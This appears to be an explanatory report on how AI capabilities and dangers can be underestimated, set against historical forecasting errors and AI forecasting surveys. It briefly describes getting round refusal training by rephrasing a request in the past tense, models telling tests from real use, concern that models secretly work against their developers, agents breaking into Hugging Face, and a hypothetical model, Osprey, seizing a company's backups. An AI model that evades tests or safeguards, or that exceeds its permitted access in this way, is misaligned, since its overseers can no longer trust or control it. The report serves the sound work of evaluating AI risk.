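# Why advanced intelligence may be underestimated by the people expected to recognise it

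## What does it mean to underestimate an advanced intelligence?

An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a computer system that can match or outdo skilled people across a wide range of mental work. To underestimate one is to think it less able, or less dangerous, than the evidence at the time supports. People can do this years before the system exists, by expecting it to arrive later than the evidence suggests or never, and they can do it while watching the finished system run. The same people can also overestimate it at either stage.

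Whether someone underestimated an advanced intelligence should be judged by the evidence available at the time, because outcomes alone can mislead. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to a breakthrough that then happens may have made no mistake, since one in ten such events should happen. But if she gives 10% to each of a hundred breakthroughs and forty of them happen, she is underestimating.

### Capability, propensity and failure

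A capability is something people could get a system to do under some realistic conditions, so a finished system can have capabilities that nobody has observed.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A locksmith, for example, can open his neighbour's front door but leaves it alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for AI models in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They judge that current methods don't reliably measure either capabilities or propensities.

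Ability and tendency also need different mathematics. In the standard statistical model of ability, the chance that a system succeeds at a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. More ability never lowers that chance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a broader model, in which each task has a lower and an upper bound and a system does well when its tendency falls between them. For example, an assistant can be too timid or too reckless for a job. The paper's experiments covered risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Systems with similar ability but different tendencies got predictably different results. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which builds on this work, uses standing instructions to move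 an AI model up and down a scale from −3 to +3 on each tendency, so a measurement taken under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

People can underestimate the danger of a system by wrongly believing that it could not do something harmful, or that it would not. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models would do with dangerous tools and under pressure, and found that safe behaviour was largely unrelated to general ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessments of both capability and propensity, and acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Such assessment is still at an early stage. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, includes only one propensity assessment, a test of honesty, which it presents as a first step.

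A failure mode is a specific way in which a system, or the arrangements meant to keep it safe, can go wrong. It is unrecognised if the people responsible are not guarding against it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models trained to refuse harmful requests. Researchers found that they could get round this training by putting the request in the past tense. The developers had recognised what their models knew, which is why they trained them to refuse, but they had not guarded against a change of tense.

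In this report, a miss means judging that a capability or danger is absent when it is present, and a false alarm means judging that it is present when it is absent.

### Who tests AI systems, and when

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and Bengio and colleagues describe how developers build them in stages. Forecasters and academic researchers should foresee a model's capabilities before training starts. The developer then gathers and cleans data and pre-trains a base model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, staff refine that model with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, alternating this with tests until the results meet their specification. The developer's own testers should notice danger at this stage through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores,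 and red-teaming, in which people act as attackers to find weaknesses. Engineers next connect the model to tools, memory and filters, and the company deploys it, often internally first. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, have mostly become involved shortly before public release. After release, the company monitors how people use the product, while customers and security researchers report problems.

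That late arrival of outsiders has become a point of dispute. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version come too late for dangers that arise during development or internal use, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo's business is testing AI systems, so it has an interest in deeper access, but its point about timing holds regardless, because a test just before release cannot prevent damage done months earlier. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would examine how the developer monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models behave as their developers intend, and they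 would publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started bringing in outside researchers to assess AI risks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* describes Anthropic's arrangement with a team of six from METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and that METR will study alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training by reward). It also reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

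The access is narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The restriction probably matters most for unrecognised failure modes. Assessors can test for failures already on a list, but worries that nobody has written down tend to come up in chance remarks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo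 also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Governments also test AI models, within limits. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework that is voluntary for developers (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). It directs agencies to build classified tests of models' skill at cyberattack and defence, and to ask developers for up to 30 days' access to models above a secret threshold before their first release to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the framework for having the director of the National Security Agency both help set the standard and make the final decision on which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert in a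 position to catch an error.

### Four points at which recognition can fail

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three ways evaluation can go wrong: a capability may go undetected, people may misunderstand its significance, or other priorities may override an accurate result. Forecasting can also fail earlier, before there is anything to evaluate. Underestimation can therefore occur at four points: forecasting, judging, testing and responding. People could underestimate an invented model, Osprey, at each of them. Suppose that Osprey can start from an ordinary user's account on a company's network and take control of the company's backups within three days, without help.

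**Forecasting.** Two years before Osprey exists, its developer asks a panel of experts when a model will have Osprey's abilities. The median answer is eight years, so the company plans to have a secure testing site in year five. Osprey arrives in year two, before the site has been built. The panel needed to give a wider range of dates, and the company needed a plan for the early end of that range. A better test would not have helped the panel, because there was no model to test yet.

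A security engineer watches a copy of Osprey, a model halfway through its training, at work. It is most of the way to the backups, but it takes a route she does not recognise and makes several clumsy mistakes, so she concludes that it is flailing. The evidence is on her screen, but she misjudges it. It would help her to have a score that does not depend on how skilled the work looks to her, such as whether the model reached the backups and how long a human expert would have needed.

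Before release, testers give Osprey one attempt at a task, with one hour and no tools. It fails, and they write that it lacks the capability. They have overlooked the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test brought out and what the same system can do with better prompts, tools and time. The remedy is to run a more generous test and to report this result more modestly, as a failure to do the task in one hour.

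**Responding.** An outside team then gives Osprey the full three days, and it reaches the backups in four runs out of ten. The team's memo arrives six days before the launch, just after a rival has released a competing product, and a manager defers the problem to the next version. Everyone who needs to know about the problem now does, so further testing would only repeat the finding. The company had not set a threshold in advance or named a person with the power to stop the launch.

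Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing the measures they plan to take as their models become more capable. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. There is still little evidence that they work in practice.

A later success can make up for an earlier failure among the four. If the official test had caught Osprey, the bad forecast would have left the company with less time to prepare but done little other harm. After a failure to respond, no further step before release can correct the mistake, so only monitoring after release remains.

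Safeguards can also work against an intelligence that nobody has recognised. Sienicki and Sienicki set out four steps for intervention (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and point out that some safeguards skip most of them. Automatic limits can stop an action before anyone knows what is behind it, and a model without permission to touch live networks has fewer ways to do harm with a skill everybody overlooked. Underestimating Osprey is most dangerous where people have relaxed such limits because they believed it was harmless.

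### Misses, false alarms and what each one costs

A judgement about danger can come out in four ways.

| | People judge the danger present | People judge the danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is present** | Correct warning. Cost: safeguards and delay that were worth having. | **Miss.** Cost: the danger finds people unprepared, and some of the harm may be permanent. |
| **The danger is absent** | **False alarm.** Cost: a useful system comes late, rules do nothing or do damage, and the next warning finds fewer listeners. | Correct all-clear. Cost: only that of the check. |

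Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the evidence dilemma. Acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Their survey describes how tests can err in both directions. Pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system is in real work. But models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability.

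How readily people should raise an alarm depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that the danger is present, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm, and count only the harm from errors. A warning is then worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, people should warn whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. They are right to do so even though about nine in ten warnings given near that threshold will be false.

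Several developers made this kind of choice in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies judged it too risky to wait and find out, so they added extra safeguards when they released the models. Nobody has established which row of the table those models belong in.

An examiner also can't be judged by his misses alone. Suppose two examiners each inspect a hundred models, twenty of which are dangerous. The nervous examiner misses two dangerous models and raises false alarms about forty harmless ones. The sceptical examiner misses ten and raises four false alarms. The nervous examiner is the better choice only if a miss does more than four and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. An examiner who condemned every model without inspecting it would miss nothing, but his warnings would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish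 dangerous models from harmless ones. Changing how readily an examiner warns only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, he has to get better at telling the two kinds of model apart.

Another weakness of historical examples is that people remember some judgements and forget others. They remember the expert who called a machine impossible shortly before somebody built it, but have less reason to remember the experts who rightly dismissed perpetual-motion machines. Successful warnings can also be forgotten, or mistaken for false alarms because people acted on them and the harm never came. To show that experts lean towards underestimation, a researcher would have to start with predictions collected before the outcomes were known and count the right and wrong ones, both among predictions that something would happen and among predictions that it wouldn't.

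## What do past technological surprises show about expert foresight?

The case that experts underestimate new technology usually rests on a few stories about flight, rockets and the atom. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted such stories into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, an expert has all the facts he needs but will not accept the conclusion they lead to. In a failure of imagination, he reasons correctly from the facts he has but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Better reasoning would have corrected the first kind of error, but an expert who lacked a fact that nobody had could only have allowed for more uncertainty.

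### Atomic power before fission

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Accounts differ on whether he qualified the remark. The wording that Today in Science History reproduces from the next day's *Times* has no qualification, and neither does the cable printed in New Zealand in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). But Badash (1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, quotes Rutherford as speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. With that qualifier, the remark was correct about the physics of 1933.

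Physicists at the time split nuclei by firing protons at them. The protons had to be very fast because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other. The American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* recounts Rutherford's reasoning that accelerating the protons took more energy than splitting the nuclei released. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, calls this perfectly reasonable and compares the scheme to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. Newspaper readers made the mistake of concluding that no other method would yield power either. James Chadwick had announced the discovery of the neutron in February 1932, and nuclei don't repel neutrons because neutrons have no charge.

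Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, took the dismissal as a challenge. By his later account, he was crossing a street near Russell Square when he realised that an element that absorbs one neutron and emits two could sustain a chain reaction. One reaction would lead to two, then four, and to 2^n after n rounds.

On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines the patent that Szilard filed in 1934 and finds an idea much less finished than the refutation within days that popular retellings describe. Its main scheme passes particles back and forth between carbon and beryllium, and it depends on neutrons bound together in pairs, which nobody had observed. Each reaction leads to only one more, so the chain never grows. Szilard also suggested a growing chain in beryllium, but that reaction absorbs energy. He had named uranium and thorium as candidates in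 an earlier draft, then removed the passage. Wellerstein concludes that a reader in 1934 could reasonably have set the patent aside. A commenter who has studied Szilard's patents replies that bound neutrons were a respectable idea, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. That is fair, but Szilard still had no element that would work.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered the missing fact, that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Anyone who took Rutherford to have ruled out atomic power for good in 1933 had been wrong since then. Clarke classed Rutherford's view as a failure of imagination, which fits the newspaper accounts of what Rutherford said better than it fits the words Badash quotes.

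In early 1939, after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi doubted that a chain reaction was possible. The usual story, which comes from Leo Szilard's reminiscences, is that he was 90% sure it was impossible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the story on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. In this version, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when pressed he put it at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

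Fermi's 10% estimate was defensible, because nobody yet knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released spare neutrons. Within about two months, teams at Columbia University that included Szilard and Fermi had detected the neutrons, and in December 1942 Fermi ran the first reactor. Rabi had objected to how little Fermi proposed to do about a 10% chance. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

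### Lord Cherwell and the sixty-ton rocket

In the spring of 1943, British intelligence had reports from agents and prisoners that Germany was testing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde on the Baltic. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, British experts mostly assumed that the rocket burned cordite, the solid propellant used in guns. When reconnaissance aircraft photographed objects about 38 feet long in June, the experts used that assumption to estimate that each weighed 60 to 100 tons.

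Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told ministers on 29 June 1943 that he did not believe in the German long-range rocket. He argued that the Germans would hardly spend their effort on something so unwieldy, and that they had left the supposed rockets lying in the open without camouflage. He suspected a hoax to cover some real weapon, possibly a flying bomb. Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the inquiry, answered that nobody would stage a hoax that would most likely bring a heavy raid on one of Germany's most valuable research stations.

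Cherwell's argument was reasonable against a sixty-ton rocket, but the real V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons and burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Robert Goddard had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket in the United States in 1926, and Hermann Oberth had published a treatise on such rockets in Germany in 1923, but British scientists had paid the subject little attention. Later in 1943 Isaac Lubbock, a fuel expert, returned from the United States, where he had seen pumps that forced liquid fuel into a combustion chamber, and within days he sketched a workable rocket of the right size. Ten of a committee's eleven members then agreed that such a weapon was feasible. On 25 October Cherwell was still calling the rocket a "mare's nest" and assuming it would weigh sixty tons. The dispute ended in September 1944, when the first V-2 to reach London killed three people in Chiswick. Phillips (2024), in *Eighty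 years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*, adds that the dispute had been mainly about the weight of the warhead rather than the range.

Clarke counted Cherwell's scepticism as a failure of nerve. That seems right, since the facts about liquid fuel were in print. But those who believed in the rocket were also badly wrong. The National Archives' *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets*, dated 26 June 1943, rightly ruled out a hoax but gave the rocket's weight as 40 to 80 tons. Officials feared a ten-ton warhead, when the real one weighed just under a ton. *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, from the history of the Royal Air Force, gives the resulting forecast that one rocket an hour on London for a month would kill 108,000 people, or 150 per rocket. The V-2s that reached Britain killed about 2,700 people, or fewer than three each.

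The same mistaken assumption about fuel led one camp to miss the threat and the other to exaggerate it. Ministers sided with Sandys, and 597 bombers attacked Peenemünde on 17 August. The ministers were wrong about most of the weapon's details, but the decision to bomb the site depended only on whether the weapon existed.

### The first Soviet bomb

American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb got worse over three years. Steury (2005) traces them in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, as published by Atomic Archive, gives mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible". The office repeated the estimate on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet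 Union tested its bomb on 29 August. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified record, found that the office was still giving mid-1953 on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

The analysts had based their timetable for a Soviet atomic bomb on uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little rich ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere. Then a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping out 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipping papers showed it going to a Soviet uranium factory. The analysts calculated that this was enough calcium to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they rejected the result because they believed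 the Soviet Union did not have enough ore.

The analysts should have asked whether the calcium figure or the ore figure was weaker. The calcium figure came from a current source inside the plant and was supported by wartime aerial photographs. The ore figure came from surveys made before Moscow had reason to search hard for uranium, and by 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that the surveys did not include. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, trusted geology because it looked like hard data and were uneasy with informers. They also used the pace of the American project to estimate the Soviet timeline, although the Soviets had spies inside that project and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

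This is the clearest failure of nerve of the five cases. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". It was about ten months measured from the earliest date his office had thought possible, and nearly four years from the date it had called most probable.

### Farm Hall

On 6 August 1945, the Allies were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, in the online collection German History in Documents and Images, records their reaction that evening to the news from Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German nuclear project, said he did not believe a word of it. Otto Hahn had thought a bomb was twenty years away. The scientists accepted the news at nine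 o'clock, when the BBC broadcast the official announcement.

The German scientists held at Farm Hall disbelieved the news of Hiroshima for only a few hours, but their disbelief rested on a judgement made years earlier. According to the physicist Klaus Gottstein, Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' means too. About a year before Hiroshima, an official asked him whether the Americans might have a uranium bomb, and he answered "No" with complete conviction. His mistake was to assume that Germany's enemies faced similar constraints. Paul Harteck remarked at Farm Hall that the Germans could never have employed 56,000 workmen, which was true, but the Americans did not face that limit.

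Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* reproduces Heisenberg's admission to Hahn that he had never calculated how much uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can explode, a bomb would need. He then tried to work it out aloud. A kilogram contains roughly 10^24 nuclei, and if each fission yields two neutrons, splitting them all takes about 80 rounds of doubling, since 2^80 ≈ 10^24. A neutron travels some 6 centimetres between fissions, in a random direction each time, so after 80 steps it will typically be 6 × √80 ≈ 54 centimetres from where it started. He concluded that a bomb would need a ball of uranium-235 with that radius, which he estimated would weigh a ton.

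A uranium ball of that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could lift, and the method is wrong in any case. A bomb only has to be big enough for neutrons to multiply faster than they escape through the surface, which makes the radius comparable to a single step. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. On 14 August, eight days after the news, Heisenberg gave his colleagues the outline of a proper calculation. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had done it before. (Steury's aside that Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb is hard to square with this.)

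### How the stories change in the telling

Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away is weaker evidence than the wartime cases. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he confessed that he had said this to his brother Orville in 1901, two years before they flew. In a 1912 legal deposition he gave the remark as "not within our lifetime", and Fred Kelly's biography of the brothers gives the figure as a thousand years. Whatever his exact words, he was tired and on his way home from a miserable summer in which their glider had produced about a third of the lift predicted by published tables. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and made their own tables. His remark is poor evidence of what he would have forecast if asked for a probability.

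Retellings of other cases have also removed the experts' hedges. They omit Rutherford's "with our present knowledge" and turn Fermi's 10% into a flat denial. Experts, in contrast, have made their own records look better. Hillenkoetter described a four-year error as one of a few months. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how the scientists at Farm Hall, led by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, talked themselves over the following days into believing that they had never wanted a bomb.

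Collections of failed predictions also leave out correct dismissals. In March 1989, two chemists at the University of Utah announced they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and many physicists rightly dismissed the claim within weeks. Clarke left out such cases because he was collecting errors to illustrate types of error.

### What the counts show

A few researchers have scored whole sets of forecasts. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Richard Albright, 2002) assesses one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by the year 2000. A panel of judges decided that fewer than half had arrived on time. The forecasters had expected too much in most fields, but about 80% of the innovations they listed in computers and communications had arrived by 2000.

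That design scores a list of things predicted to happen, so it can only detect errors of expecting too much. It misses failures of imagination, because inventions the forecasters never thought of aren't on the list.

Forecast dates are a fairer test of whether experts expect technology too soon or too late, because a date can miss in either direction. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts from government, industry and academic sources. Of nine attributes, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation did best on timing, while expert judgement was better at predicting whether something would happen at all. Forecasters were as likely to date an event too late as too early. That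 comparison leaves out events that still have not happened, so forecasters may lean somewhat towards expecting things too soon.

In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti had experts assess predictions that military writers made in the 1990s about the technology of 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, but it differed strongly between technologies for gathering and processing information and technologies meant to have physical effects, a difference that an average hit rate for experts would hide.

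None of these studies would detect a sudden advance that nobody expected, so it helps to know how often technology jumps. The research group AI Impacts searched for sudden breaks in historical records of progress, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It found ten events that each delivered more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, including nuclear weapons, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The group had asked the public to suggest candidates, so these numbers don't measure how often such breaks occur. They do show that very large surprises happen, although a search aimed at finding them turned up only ten.

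### When experts expected too much of AI

Three founders of AI famously erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

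These researchers knew the subject better than almost anyone. Their programs had already proved theorems in logic, and they assumed the remaining progress would come in the same way. But a chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks n moves ahead has about 35^n positions to consider. Counting both sides' moves, looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million positions, and looking eight ahead means over two trillion. A method that works well on a small problem may be useless on a slightly larger one, and nothing about its success on the small problem reveals this.

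The founders of AI may not have spoken for their field. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Almost all said it would take at least twenty years, with their answers divided roughly between twenty, fifty and more than fifty. People remember Simon's twenty-year forecast, like Cherwell's dismissal of the V-2 rocket as a mare's nest, because it was wrong.

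### Wide uncertainty or a correction in one direction?

The counts do not show that experts reliably underestimate new technology, so they give no support for moving every forecast date earlier. Doing that to the AI forecasts of the 1960s, which were already too early, would have made them worse. The counts better support forecasting a wide range of dates. Forecasts since 2021, a period in which AI systems have often exceeded expectations, are a separate body of evidence.

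The cases do justify a narrower correction, which is that experts should be less confident that a thing is impossible when their reason comes down to "we could not do it", especially if the other party has more money, more people or a method they have not seen. Heisenberg judged what the Americans could build by what Germany could afford. The British rocket experts assumed that a rocket would use the fuel they knew, and the CIA's analysts assumed that the Soviets could find no more ore than the old surveys had. They all treated the limits of their own tools or information as limits on somebody else. Simon made the opposite mistake when he judged how much was left to do by the successes of his own tools.

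A forecast that ranges from next year to never gives a planner little to work with. The Soviet case suggests that planners can still prepare by setting up ways to detect the event. The CIA's 1946 range missed by only four months, and the office made its more serious mistake later, when it narrowed the range without good evidence. Meanwhile, in September 1947, General Eisenhower had given the air force the job of detecting foreign atomic tests, and by the spring of 1949 an interim network was running. According to Burr, the network's first 111 alerts all had natural causes such as earthquakes, but technicians still investigated the 112th, which came after a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September picked up radioactive dust on its filters.

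## How well have experts and forecasters predicted AI progress?

In 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The others were experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They all put their forecasts in writing, so scoring them doesn't depend on anecdotes. The tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 whose answers became known.

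Four results in AI surprised both groups. The table gives the probability that each group had put on what then happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
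| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models were behind all four results, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes captured that year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So the forecasters did not underestimate technological progress in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may therefore have been more accurate partly because they were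 enthusiastic about their own field, which happened to advance quickly. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### Contests and surveys from 2016 to 2024

Superforecasters had already badly underestimated progress on two of these benchmarks. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran on the forecasting platform Hypermind in mid-2021. The best MMLU score was then 44%. The forecasters expected 57% by June 2022, and the actual score was 68%. On MATH, where the best model had scored about 7% at the start of 2021, they expected 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. Steinhardt had expected an even lower MATH score than the forecasters did, although he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues.

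He then improved quickly. In mid-2022 he forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had seen the same surprises and still underestimated progress.

Surveys of AI researchers have a more mixed record, and the oldest is the best evidence against the idea that experts always underestimate AI. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would pass 32 milestones. Scott Alexander graded their median dates in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected and six later. Only one fell outside their 90% ranges, because AI had still not beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds when the range for that milestone ended. The researchers expected AI to write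 a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander dated the milestone to the same year.

His verdict depends partly on when he graded the forecasts. In 2023, a milestone dated to 2026 could count as early but not yet as late. All six early arrivals were milestones the researchers had dated to 2026, and nine others with that date had not yet arrived. The timing was therefore more likely to make the researchers look too cautious than too bold, but their errors in the two directions still balanced. Planned Obsolescence adds that AI advanced faster than the researchers expected in language and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

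Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median predicted date and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, they expected AI to beat professional poker players in 2027, but an AI called Pluribus had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, according to the judges, passed five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

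Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a distance instead of a date. Someone who has not studied a question may feel that six years sounds right for a problem that is hard but not hopeless. That person would answer 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the milestone is reached in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, though the same reasoning led to both. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. An ideal panel with no new information would not have moved it at all, and a panel that only picked distances would have moved it six years. The 2016 panel's accuracy may therefore have been partly luck.

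AI Impacts has also asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave the same odds for 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The latest survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Its 1,580 respondents moved the date to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

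Nobody can check these dates yet, but the changes between panels give some evidence of how well forecasters used what they knew. If each panel had made full use of the evidence, the next would have been as likely to move the date later as earlier. The date moved earlier all three times, which would happen by chance one time in eight. This is weak evidence that the earlier panels reacted too slowly, especially since the respondents changed from round to round.

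The wording of the question matters more than any of these shifts. When AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation*, the researchers give much later dates, 2138 in 2016 and 2098 in the latest round. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were still 56 years apart in 2024. Only 10% of the researchers invited to that round replied. The organisers think it underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

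### One year ahead: the forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, helped analyse the results. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. They had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, so they represent people who follow AI closely and expect a great deal of it, rather than experts in general.

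| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | close |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% | close |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | too low |
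| SWE-bench Verified: real software repairs | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Americans who name computers or technological advance as the main national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | too high |

The two close forecasts are slightly less impressive than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven problems, and a rival model might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% when it was announced, as the survey was getting under way. The organisers added this result to the survey some weeks after it opened, and respondents who knew about it had a much smaller increase left to predict.

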